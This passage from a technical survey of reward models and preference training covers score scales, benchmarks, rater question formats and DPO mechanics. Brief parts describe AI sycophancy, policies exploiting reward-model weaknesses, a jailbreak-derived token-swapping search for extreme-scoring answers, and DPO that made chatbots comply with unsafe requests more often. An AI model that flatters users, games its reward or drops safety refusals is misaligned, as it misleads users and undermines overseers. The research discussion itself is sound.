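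A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), also gives mixed evidence about framing. It used 54 prompts, half of them negative. With positive prompts, models built on Llama ranked achievement words such as "success" higher than models built on Gemma did, while the Gemma models favoured relationship words such as "love". With negative prompts, both preferences reversed, as they should. But for words about authority, loyalty and sanctity, the two families differed in the same direction under both framings. The follow-up didn't retest whether reward models separate positive words more finely.

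These models' scores for the "worst" question also aren't simply the reverse of their scores for the "best" question. In the original experiment, evasive answers such as "depends" scored well on both questions, and many tokens scored badly on both. Reward models may inherit some of this from the language models they start from. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) found that language models process negative and positive sentiment at different depths of the network, and suggests this is because words such as "rejected" and "failed" are easy to recognize without much context.

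Another possible cause is the score scale. The reward model in *Remedy* (2025), a paper on evaluating translations, gives raw scores mostly between 4 and 6. The logistic function turns 4 into 0.982 and 6 into 0.998, which makes good and excellent translations look almost the same. Dividing the raw scores by 1.8 first would give 0.90 and 0.97. The compression can happen at either end of the scale. *RewardVerse* (2026) examined six reward models for video and found that two gave mostly low scores and two gave many scores near the top of their range.

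But a floor on the scores can't explain the results for the small Gemma model, because it can score longer answers well below the −9.63 it gave the worst single token. Christian and colleagues searched for high-scoring and low-scoring longer answers with a method first proposed for breaking chatbots' safety training. The method starts with filler text and repeatedly swaps tokens, using the gradient to find swaps that raise or lower the score. For the question "What is the best thing ever?", it found answers scoring 9.68 and −16.97.

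The lowest-scoring long answers were mostly programming gibberish, which scored nearly as badly on the question about the worst thing ever. An extremely low score can therefore mean that an answer is nonsense rather than harmful. One-token answers are unlike the full answers that reward models usually learn from, and their scores partly reflect how common a word is. Even after the researchers controlled for sentiment, more common words scored significantly higher in eight of the ten models on the "worst" question.

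### Why a wide spread isn't the same as good judgement

Slopes and skewness measure how far apart the scores are, but a developer needs to know whether they are in the right order. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) shows that a reward model can order answers correctly even when the gaps between its scores are wrong. If answers have whole-number levels of quality and the model's error on each is less than half a level, it will always rank a better answer above a worse one, but it can score two equally good answers almost a full level apart. A wide spread in scores among good answers may therefore be partly error.

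A wide spread among bad answers can even do harm. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse this risk in best-of-*N* sampling. Let right answers have an average score of μ₁ and a standard deviation of σ₁, and wrong answers an average of μ₂ and a standard deviation of σ₂. If the scores follow bell curves, right answers score higher on average and wrong answers vary more, then the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at about

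N = exp((μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₂ − σ₁)²))

With averages of 2 and 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 2, that happens at around seven answers. Beyond that, increasing *N* makes the reward model more likely to choose a wrong answer. A reward model that gave all wrong answers similarly low scores would be safer for this purpose.

### Agreement with human rankings

Christian and colleagues also compared the order of the scores with human votes. On the website EloEverything, visitors see a pair of items from Wikipedia, which can be things, people or concepts, and pick the one they rank higher. The researchers collected 1.8 million of these comparisons from 12,515 users and had the reward models score more than 7,000 of the same items as answers to a question about the greatest thing, person or concept.

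They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0 means the rankings agree on half the pairs, as they would by chance.

| Comparison | τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Two reward models, all items | 0.55 | 78% |
| Reward models and voters, all items | 0.29 | 65% |
| Reward models and voters, voters' top 100 | 0.19 | 60% |
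| Reward models and voters, voters' bottom 100 | 0.08 | 54% |

This is better evidence than the spread of the scores, and it supports the same conclusion. But the difference in τ between the top and bottom items could easily be due to chance. For two unrelated rankings of 100 items, τ typically differs from zero by about 0.07, so the difference between two such values has a typical error of about 0.10, close to the observed difference of 0.11. Using ten models reduces the error only a little, because the models agree with each other much more than with the voters.

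The votes are also uneven. "Evolution" appeared in 3,195 comparisons and the rapper Mac Miller in six. If the lowest-ranked items have fewer votes, their human ranking is less reliable, which would lower its agreement with the reward models at the bottom even if the models were equally good at both ends.

Some individual errors are more worrying than the averages. Voters ranked the Holocaust last, but most of the models placed it substantially higher. Voters ranked "Black people" at about 203, while the models' average rank was 6,591. In the one-token test, the small Llama model gave "homosexuals" a lower score than "raping". Christian and colleagues suspect that identity groups appear too often in the unsafe or rejected answers that reward models train on. Making finer distinctions among low scores wouldn't correct these errors, because the models had learned something false about what is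 bad.

The top-ranked item also varied between models. Five ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. A developer can't assume that test results for one reward model apply to another, even if both do well on the same leaderboard.

### Benchmarks with several bad answers

Results are more favourable in tests that use full answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. In five of its six categories, a reward model scores one acceptable answer and three bad ones, and succeeds if the acceptable answer gets the highest score. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The published results include four of the ten models that Christian and colleagues studied.

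| Reward model | Safety | Mathematics | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 95.8% | 70.0% | 37.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 94.2% | 70.5% | 40.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 96.9% | 67.2% | 37.5% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 91.8% | 63.9% | 45.0% |

How well these models recognized a bad answer depended on what was wrong with it. When a request should have been declined, they were very good at scoring a refusal above three answers that complied. They were much worse at checking whether an answer followed instructions such as "Answer without the letter u".

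The safety result is limited because the correct choice in every safety example is the answer that doesn't comply, so a reward model that simply scored refusals higher would also do well. The benchmark also doesn't measure how a model orders the three bad answers, so a model could score 100% without distinguishing a rude answer from a dangerous one.

Each question in the sixth category, Ties, has several right and several wrong answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Every right answer should outscore every wrong one, and the gap between the two groups should be larger than the spread among the right answers. If "red" scores 5, "green" 4 and "brown" 2, the gap is 2 and the spread is 1, so the model passes. Ties checks whether a model makes needless distinctions among good answers but has no matching test for bad ones.

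Newer evaluations still have this gap. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) uses five benchmarks, including RewardBench 2 and PPE Correctness, which has 32 answers to each of 2,555 prompts. PPE Correctness labels each answer as correct or incorrect, so it can show when a reward model scores a wrong answer above a right one, but not which of two wrong answers is worse. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) comes closer by testing whether a reward model can identify the worst of several answers to the same question.

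A more direct test would use answers that people have rated from 0 to 4, as in HelpSteer. A developer could compare how often a reward model ranks an answer rated 1 above one rated 0 with how often it ranks an answer rated 4 above one rated 3. Raters would need to agree about equally often on both sets of pairs. Otherwise, lower accuracy on bad answers might only mean that people found them harder to rank.

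Some researchers think reward models' more damaging weakness is in judging the best answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue from a theoretical analysis that policies learn to exploit a reward model mainly because it can't reliably tell excellent answers from great ones. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) also describes cases where reward models failed to recognize high-quality literary or technical writing. A reward model can be weak at both ends of the scale, because excellent answers, like bad ones, are rare in training data. Accuracy on bad answers matters more when a policy still produces harmful ones, while improving a policy that already writes good answers depends more on accuracy at the top.

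### The comparison with recommenders

Recommenders and reward models both tend to learn the most detail where they have the most useful feedback. A retrieval model trained on likes learns which baking videos a viewer prefers, but it pushes down videos the viewer hates and videos they haven't seen in much the same way. In the one-token test, code fragments, insults and violent crimes all ranked near the bottom. As with a shopping recommender, reversing the ranking to find the "worst thing" wouldn't work well, because many of the tokens that scored worst as the "greatest thing" were also terrible answers for the "worst thing".

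Google had to add a term for dislikes to its retrieval model's loss. The Bradley–Terry loss used to train reward models already covers rejected answers, so if these models judge bad answers less sharply than good ones, the cause must be something other than a missing term, such as which answers raters compare.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, make it possible to separate the effect of the loss from that of the data. They study a common way to build comparisons, in which a developer samples *N* answers and pairs the best with another answer. In the simplest version, the rejected answer is a separate random draw. Let *F* be the share of the language model's answers that are no better than a given answer. With unlimited, error-free comparisons, their formula implies that the score gap between a better answer *a* and a worse answer *b*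 is about

gap = (N − 1) · log(F(a) / F(b))

In this ideal case, the reward model would separate bad answers much more than good ones. For *N* = 4, answers at the 1st and 10th percentiles would be 6.9 points apart, while those at the 90th and 99th would be 0.29 apart.

Real datasets are limited, and pairing the best answer with a random other one rarely compares two bad answers. Suppose a developer samples four answers per prompt and chooses pairs this way. Both answers in a pair come from the worst tenth only if all four do, so this happens in one pair in 10,000. Both come from the best tenth in about one pair in 53. Pairing the best answer with the worst would make both kinds of pair equally rare, at one in 10,000. With two answers per prompt, each kind would make up 1% of pairs.

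Even when raters see two bad answers, they may not say which is worse. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) told its raters to choose "Neither response is valid" when both answers were so bad that picking a winner was pointless. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) found that 17.0% of votes between two language models' answers were "both are bad".

Developers also have a reason to favour pairs of good answers. *AIR* (2025) trained language models with DPO on pairs with similar gaps in quality, and got better results when the chosen answer was good than when it was mediocre or poor. Favouring such pairs may make a chatbot more helpful, but a reward model trained on them would have fewer examples from which to learn the difference between a poor answer and a harmful one.

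## Choosing what to ask raters

To get a reward model to judge bad answers well, developers can change both the answers they show raters and the question they ask. Suppose a rater sees two answers about a medicine, one recommending ten times the safe dose and the other five times.

| Question | The rater's reply | What the reply leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Which is better? | The second | Whether either is safe |
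| By how much? | Slightly | Whether either is safe |
| How good is each, from 0 to 4? | 0 and 0 | Which is worse |
| Is each acceptable? | No and no | Which is worse, and how bad they are |
| What is wrong with each? | The dose is too high | How much this error matters compared with others |

Only the last three questions can show that both answers are bad. The questions also differ in how long raters take to answer them and how often raters agree with each other.

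### Ratings and comparisons

*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) tests whether people find comparisons easier than ratings and make them more reliably, as many researchers assume. Sixteen people rated 800 German-to-English translations of TED talks from 1 to 5, and 14 people compared the same translations in 400 pairs. A quarter of the items appeared twice, to check whether raters agreed with themselves. The paper measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

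| | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| The same, after adjusting for harsh and lenient raters | 0.28 | |
| Raters' agreement with themselves | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| How easy raters found the task, from 1 to 10 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Correlation of the trained reward model with translation quality | 0.22 | 0.13 |

Raters found comparisons slightly easier than ratings, but they agreed with each other about equally often in both formats, and the difference in how often they agreed with their own earlier judgments wasn't statistically significant. The reward model trained on ratings improved the translation system more, raising its score on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, from 27.0 to 28.1, while the model trained on comparisons raised it to 27.8.

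Kreutzer and colleagues emphasize the reliability of the ratings, but ratings also did better in their simulations, with a correlation of 0.26 against 0.13 for comparisons. A program generated those labels from reference translations, so human inconsistency can't explain the gap. A more likely reason is that 800 ratings contain more information than 400 choices. The models were small and dated from 2018, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to current reward models.

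The two formats can also produce different verdicts on the same answers. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings and comparisons for 500 pairs of chatbot answers and found that the two formats disagreed about 60% of the time. Most of these disagreements were between a tie in one format and a winner in the other, which happened in 45% of the pairs. The formats produced opposite winners in only 14%. Raters using the same format also disagree often. One rater's comparison matched the verdict of three others 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side called a tie.

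Much of this noise cancels out over many judgements. On one dataset, *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) found a rank correlation of 0.85 between experts' direct scores and scores calculated from people's comparisons.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on current reward models. Raters scored the helpfulness of each answer from 0 to 4, then judged one of two answers slightly better, better or much better than the other. The researchers trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on each kind of label and tested them on RewardBench. In its safety category, the model has to score a refusal differently from an answer that complies with an unsafe request.

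| Training labels | Overall accuracy | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% | 94.6% |
| Comparisons, winner only | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7% | 93.2% |
| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7% | 94.3% |

Weighting multiplies the Bradley–Terry loss by 1, 2 or 3, depending on how strong the preference is. When preference strength was included, comparisons did about as well as ratings. The clearest result is that discarding preference strength hurts performance, since differences of less than a point mean little on a test of 2,985 items.

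Comparisons also recorded preferences that ratings missed. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. But the rating-trained model's scores are easier to interpret. They usually stay between 0 and 4, where 0 means "not helpful", while the best comparison-trained model's scores for RewardBench answers ranged from −33.5 to 2.7. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend models trained on ratings for filtering data.

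Published agreement figures can mislead a developer who is choosing between formats. Raters' agreement on which answer was better, and by how much, was 0.49 at first and 0.88 in the final dataset, compared with 0.79 for helpfulness ratings. These figures are weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Before calculating the final figure, the researchers kept only the three most similar judgements of each pair, then removed the 10% of pairs on which even these differed widely and the 22% with no clear winner. The 0.88 figure therefore doesn't show that people compare answers more consistently than they rate them.

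### What "much better" measures

Some developers pay for graded preferences but don't train on the grades. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Llama 3 team collected four grades, merged the top two in training and discarded the rest. The paper proposes giving each grade a number instead, such as by telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that answer. Training would use this share, *z*, as RosePO uses the chance that a label is right, so the loss is smallest when σ(gap) = *z*. The gap would be 1.1 for *z* = 0.75 and 0 for a tie (*z* = 0.5). In the paper's experiments, finer grades made reward models more accurate, and so did including some ties.

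*Beyond Binary Preferences* instead lets the training program work out what the grades mean. It learns a set of thresholds, ζ, along with the scores:

P(grade above the threshold) = σ(gap − ζ)

Suppose "better" starts at a threshold of 1 and "much better" at 3. With a score gap of 2, a rater has a 27% chance of choosing "much better", a 46% chance of "better" and a 27% chance of something weaker. Compared with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, this method cut a Llama model's errors on RewardBench from 433 to 282. The average size of an error also fell, from 3.8 points to 0.5, but that drop is harder to interpret because the method penalizes large thresholds, which may shrink the whole scale of scores.

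One version learns separate thresholds for positive and negative grades, in case people are more reluctant to praise strongly than to criticize strongly. It can't test that idea, because "the first answer is much better" and "the second answer is much worse" are the same judgement, and the sign depends only on which answer came first. Separate thresholds could capture an effect of order, and Wang and colleagues found that raters preferred the second answer slightly more often than the first (41.6% of the time versus 36.5%). But the version with matching thresholds had the higher average in 10 of 12 tests.

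A more serious problem is that agreement among raters doesn't measure how bad a fault is. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out that nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and accurate health advice to dangerous advice, so the Bradley–Terry model gives both pairs a similar gap in reward. Defining "slightly better" as 75% support has the same weakness, because it measures how many people prefer an answer, not how strongly they prefer it.

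They also prove that no algorithm can always find the best language model from winner-only labels. For example, one model may be better on a medical prompt and another on a prompt about style. A developer who cares mostly about medicine and one who cares mostly about style could supply exactly the same labels, even though they would want different models.

Whitfill and Slocum measured importance by asking people how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. Five people made more than 25,000 of these judgements, and they said this took 6% to 10% longer than choosing a winner. The table compares models trained on winners with models trained on these amounts.

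| How often the model favours the answer people preferred | Winners only | Amounts |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |

Training on the amounts raters said they would pay to replace one response with another hardly changed the model's overall accuracy, but it shifted what the model learned from style to substance. Nobody paid real money, so the amounts are statements of opinion. They also don't establish whether a response is good or bad in itself, because the training loss uses only the difference between two scores. For example, a rater might pay very little to replace one dangerous dose with another because both are bad.

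### Whether an answer is acceptable

Asking raters whether an answer is acceptable, as Safe RLHF does with its safety labels, directly sets the zero point between acceptable and unacceptable answers. How much information these labels carry depends on how often raters say no. As the share of harmful answers in Safe RLHF fell from about half to 2.45%, the average information per label fell from almost 1 bit to 0.17 bits. This is another reason to keep finding prompts that produce bad answers.

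Adding a "neither" option to a comparison is an easy way to ask whether either answer is acceptable, but the instructions for using it matter. Wang and colleagues reserved the option for pairs so bad that picking a winner was pointless. A rater could follow that instruction and still pick a winner between two fluent, well-organized answers that both recommend a dangerous dose. Asking raters whether they would be willing to show either answer to a user sets a higher standard.

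### Asking for the errors

People judging a long answer can easily miss a single false statement and go by the writing style instead, as *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) warns. Asking raters to mark what is wrong makes them look for such statements.

Asking raters for detailed feedback can take little extra time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), raters marked passages they liked or disliked, gave reasons and picked the better of two answers. This took 455 seconds per pair, only slightly longer than the 419 for picking alone, probably because most of the work is reading. The raters marked 4.7 disliked passages per answer and only 0.5 liked ones. Paid raters who are looking for faults therefore give far more negative feedback than people scrolling through a feed.

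Reading several answers takes longer than reading one. But in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), raters took about six minutes to mark the errors in a single answer, the same time they took to compare four answers.

Raters' consistency depends on how precise the labels have to be. Wu and colleagues found that people agreed more often about whether a sentence contained a particular type of error than about which answer was better, but they seldom marked exactly the same words. CH-Wang and colleagues also found negligible agreement on exact passages. Their raters didn't have to mark every fault, so an unmarked sentence, like a video with no feedback, doesn't show whether the rater approved of it or skipped it.

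The number of errors found also depends on who does the annotation. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) compared two sets of annotations made with MQM, a detailed scheme for marking translation errors. One contained seven times as many errors per segment as the other, mainly because different people had made them. A developer who changes rating companies could therefore see a model's error count jump without any change in the model. The same paper found that a simpler scheme without error categories saved time with no loss of quality. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) identifies dropping the categories as the main reason the simpler scheme is faster.

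CH-Wang and colleagues turned the marked faults into training data by having the language model rewrite the disliked passages one at a time. Each new version became the chosen answer and the version before it the rejected one. When human judges compared the models, the one trained on rewrites had an Elo rating of 1634, versus 1465 for one trained on ordinary comparisons. On the usual scale, that gap means the first model would win about 73% of the time.

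Part of the difference in ratings comes from the rewriting, because the model trained on ordinary comparisons never saw the improved answers. The experiment was also small, with 277 marked answers and a model with 8 billion parameters, and the plausible range for the difference is 4 to 247 points.

### The argument for learning mainly from errors

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026), a position paper without new experiments, argues that developers should put much more effort into learning what people reject. Its central claim is that preferences and errors have different structures.

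Which answer is better depends on who is asking, what they already know and what they plan to do. These factors also interact, since the right amount of detail depends on the reader's expertise and changes what counts as concise. No finite set of comparisons could cover every combination. By contrast, the claim that Paris is the capital of Germany is wrong for every reader. Cheng describes errors as discrete, independent and checkable. Prohibitions on errors also accumulate, because a new one never brings back an answer that an earlier one ruled out. With enough prohibitions, almost any remaining answer should be acceptable.

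The paper also attributes sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter people or agree with their mistakes, to comparisons. Raters have to reduce many considerations to one choice, and they sometimes choose an answer because it agrees with the user. A reward model can learn this simple preference for agreement more easily than the considerations behind good judgement. If raters list errors instead, a false statement counts against an answer even if the answer is agreeable.

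Some errors are clear-cut, but many are matters of degree. Wu and colleagues trained a model to detect irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent passages, and it was right 69.6% of the time. All 20 of the model's mistakes that they examined involved background information that one reader might find useful and another irrelevant. So whether something is an error can depend on context, just as a preference can.

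People may also have about as many kinds of complaint as kinds of praise. CH-Wang and colleagues sorted the reasons that three people gave for their opinions of 100 answers into 19 kinds of fault and 20 kinds of merit.

The higher agreement on specific errors supports Cheng's claim that errors are easier to check. But the advantage may come from asking a specific question, whether or not it concerns errors. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model on raters' choices of which answer left out less information, and it predicted those choices 70.9% of the time. Another model, trained on comparisons of overall quality, predicted its raters' choices only 57.2% of the time.

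A rejection is much more useful when it comes with a reason. Cheng writes that a single "undesirable" label excludes a whole region of possible answers. Without a reason, though, nobody knows which region. For example, a dislike of a barbecue video doesn't show whether the viewer objects to food, the creator or the rabbits.

Prohibitions can also conflict. Adding one never makes an excluded answer acceptable again, but it can rule out the last good answer. "Leave out nothing relevant" and "include nothing irrelevant" are both reasonable, and Wu and colleagues show what happens when developers enforce the second more strictly. The scores below come from the paper's own reward models, and higher is better in the middle three columns.

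| Weight on avoiding irrelevance | Relevance | Factual accuracy | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.24 | 110 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.14 | 99 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.76 | −0.23 | 75 |

As the weight increased, answers became more relevant but also shorter, less complete and less accurate. A developer who has a list of errors still has to decide how much of one fault to accept to avoid another.

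An answer can also be free of errors without being good. "I can't help with that" contains no false statement, contradiction or dangerous instruction. A developer could add unhelpfulness to the list of errors, but raters would then have to decide how helpful an answer should be, the kind of open-ended judgement the list was supposed to avoid. When Wu and colleagues removed the reward for completeness, the answers stayed concise and factual but left out relevant information. They didn't become refusals, so this is evidence for a mild form of the problem.

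The argument about flattery also has a gap, because ratings depend on what the rater knows. A rater who shares the user's mistaken belief may mark a correct answer as an error, while one who checks the facts first may choose the correct answer in a comparison. Cheng says that no amount of preference data can solve the problem. That is probably true of more data from the same raters, but data from better-informed raters might solve it.

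As evidence, the paper cites lower rates of sycophancy in Claude, which Anthropic trained with Constitutional AI, a method based on written principles. But Claude differs from other chatbots in many other ways, and Constitutional AI also uses comparisons, in which an AI model chooses between answers.

Cheng's leading example of training only on wrong answers comes from mathematics, where a program can check the result. The proposed explanation is that the model is already fairly likely to produce right answers, so suppressing wrong ones leaves mostly right ones. The method won't work as well for a weak model, or for a task where nobody can reliably identify the wrong answers.

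Cheng accepts that negative constraints aren't enough for everything, and that helpfulness, creativity and tone may be hard to capture with them. In practice, Cheng proposes using them for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency, and learning the rest from preferences. This proposal is easier to defend than the general theory because it mostly asks raters "what is wrong?" about faults that people can check.

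### A procedure for choosing

The right question depends on what the developer will do with the replies.

| Purpose | Main question |
|---|---|
| Choose between answers to the same prompt, or train a policy to write better ones | Which is better, and by how much? |
| Filter a dataset that covers many prompts | How good is this answer, on a scale with a written meaning for each number? |
| Block answers, or decline to respond | Is this answer acceptable under a written standard? |
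| Correct answers or find recurring faults | What is wrong, and where? |
| Decide which failures to fix first | How much is the better answer worth? |

After choosing the main question, a developer can test it on a small scale before paying for a full dataset:

1. Add a second question that covers what the first leaves out. Raters who compare answers can also say whether each is acceptable, and raters who give two answers the lowest score can say which is worse.
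2. Include pairs in which both answers are bad. Otherwise, even a good question won't show which bad answers are worse.
3. Give the same items to several raters, and show each rater some items twice. Measure agreement separately for good and bad answers, before removing any disagreements.
4. If raters mark errors, have them record which sentences they checked and found no fault with. This separates approval from silence.
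5. Record the time per item, including reading. A second question about an answer that someone has already read may cost little.
6. Train a small reward model on each format and evaluate it with more than one question. Bansal and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of 64 answers and compared the results with those of an older OpenAI model. When people judged by comparison, the answers picked by the comparison-trained model won 45.1% of the time and those picked by the rating-trained model 39.2%. When people judged by rating, the two did about equally well, with the rating-trained model slightly ahead.

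## Training a language model on rejected answers

Developers can also skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the chosen and rejected answers without reinforcement learning. DPO directly lowers the probability of each rejected answer. It can lower that probability too much, whereas dislikes in a recommender usually have too little effect.

### How DPO works

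Rafailov and colleagues start from the earlier formula for the best policy under a penalty of strength β for leaving the starting model π₀, and solve it for the score:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Every policy therefore implies a set of scores. An answer's score depends on how much more probable it is under the policy than under the starting model, plus an amount that is the same for all answers to the prompt. *Z*(*x*) is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute, but it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one score from the other. That leaves

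gap = β log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))

loss = −log σ(gap)

Suppose the starting model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.1 and the rejected one 0.01. The policy begins as a copy of the starting model, so the gap is 0 and the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, doubling the chosen answer's probability and halving the rejected one's would widen the gap to 0.14 and lower the loss to 0.63.

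Differentiating the loss gives the push on each log-probability:

push on log π(chosen) = +β(1 − σ(gap))

push on log π(rejected) = −β(1 − σ(gap))

The updates to the chosen and rejected answers are equal and opposite, and they shrink as the gap widens, as they do for a reward model's scores. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model can degenerate without the factor that shrinks them, 1 − σ(gap).

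The balance disappears if we measure the push on the probabilities themselves. A logarithm changes at the rate 1/π, so the chain rule gives

push on π(chosen) = +β(1 − σ(gap)) / π(chosen)

push on π(rejected) = −β(1 − σ(gap)) / π(rejected)

Dividing by the chosen answer's probability, 0.1, multiplies the push up by 10, and dividing by the rejected answer's probability, 0.01, multiplies the push down by 100. The push down is therefore ten times as strong as the push up. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that, in general, this ratio equals the chosen answer's probability divided by the rejected answer's. If the rejected answer were the more probable one, the push up would be stronger.

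In *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024) conclude that DPO teaches a model what to avoid more readily than what to write. They measure the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers relative to the starting model, so the ratio between these two relative probabilities begins at 1 and moves away from 1 as training separates the answers. Their argument is mathematical, with no experiments.

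A tenfold gradient doesn't produce a tenfold change, though, because training adjusts the network's parameters rather than the probabilities directly. If the two answers had separate logits in a single softmax, DPO would raise one logit and lower the other by the same amount. Changing each logit by 0.1 would take the chosen answer from 0.100 to 0.109 and the rejected one from 0.010 to 0.009. The chosen answer would gain about nine times as much probability as the rejected one lost. *3D-Properties* (2024) also finds that DPO's gradients may stay stable for a single token, and that the problem arises with whole answers.

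Two other features of the loss better explain why DPO can go wrong. First, the loss depends only on how the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers change relative to each other, so it can fall while both answers become less probable. If the preferred answer's probability dropped from 0.1 to 0.05 and the rejected answer's from 0.01 to 0.0005, the loss would fall from 0.69 to 0.58.

Second, the push fades slowly. With β = 0.1, the gap reaches 2 only when the odds between the two answers have shifted by a factor of 485 million. Long answers that differ throughout can reach that shift through small changes to many tokens, but similar answers have too few differing tokens. *As Simple as Fine-tuning* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two solutions to a sum that differ in one token, "8" or "7", with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.05. If the two tokens started out equally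 probable, the gap is only 0.28, and DPO still pushes at 86% of its initial strength.

### When the chosen answer becomes less probable

Training a language model to prefer chosen answers over rejected ones can lower the probability of the chosen answers too. Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). The probability that the chosen and rejected answers lose must go to other answers. This is harmless if those answers are as good as the chosen one, but Razin and colleagues call it catastrophic if the other answers are much worse.

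The cause lies in how a language model picks its next token. It works like the retrieval model described earlier, with one list of numbers for the text so far and one for each token in the vocabulary. DPO moves the list for the text in the direction

list for the chosen token − list for the rejected token

and this changes the logit of every token, including those that appear in neither answer.

Suppose a developer trains a model to prefer "No" to "Never", and the lists for these two tokens differ in only one entry, which roughly encodes agreement. The entry is −2 for "No", −3 for "Never" and 2 for "Yes". The chosen token's entry minus the rejected token's is −2 − (−3) = +1, so training raises the matching entry in the list for the text. The table uses made-up starting logits and shows the effect of raising that entry by 1 while the token lists stay fixed.

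| Token | Agreement entry | Logit before | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | −2 | 3 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| Never | −3 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Yes | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.08 | 0.86 |

The loss has improved because "No" is now more likely relative to "Never" than before, but the model outputs "Yes". "No" differs from "Never" in being less negative, and "Yes" is less negative still.

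Training a language model to prefer one answer to another can make the preferred answer less likely. Razin and colleagues trained three small models with DPO, each time on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the probability shifted to variants such as a lower-case "yes".

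For longer answers, the researchers measure similarity with the lists that the model computes at each token. They add up these lists over the chosen answer to get *H*⁺ and over the rejected answer to get *H*⁻, and calculate

CHES score = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

A higher score predicts more displacement. When models were trained on groups of 512 pairs, the chosen answers' log-probabilities fell more for groups with higher scores, without exception in the main tests. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other didn't predict displacement.

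One experiment used direct preference optimization (DPO) to try to make two chatbots refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to every request. If one refused and the other complied, the refusal was marked as preferred. If both refused or both complied, a reward model picked the preferred answer. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It fell by similar amounts on prompts the models hadn't trained on.

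In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. As with "No" and "Never", training a model to prefer one refusal to another made it comply more often. Razin and colleagues also trained separately on only pairs of refusals and only pairs of harmful answers, and the model refused less often in both cases.

Pairs of bad answers can be useful for training a reward model, but they can make a policy more dangerous if a developer uses them for DPO.

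Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the damage and raised the refusal rate. Adding a loss term that trains the model to imitate the chosen answers also stopped the fall, but raised the refusal rate less. Developers often use DPO without this problem, and Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement may usually be harmless in general instruction-following, where many answers are about equally good.

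### How other losses weaken the push

If training lowers the probability of rejected answers too persistently, developers can use a loss that has less effect on an answer as it becomes less probable. Three such losses also work with single answers labeled good or bad.

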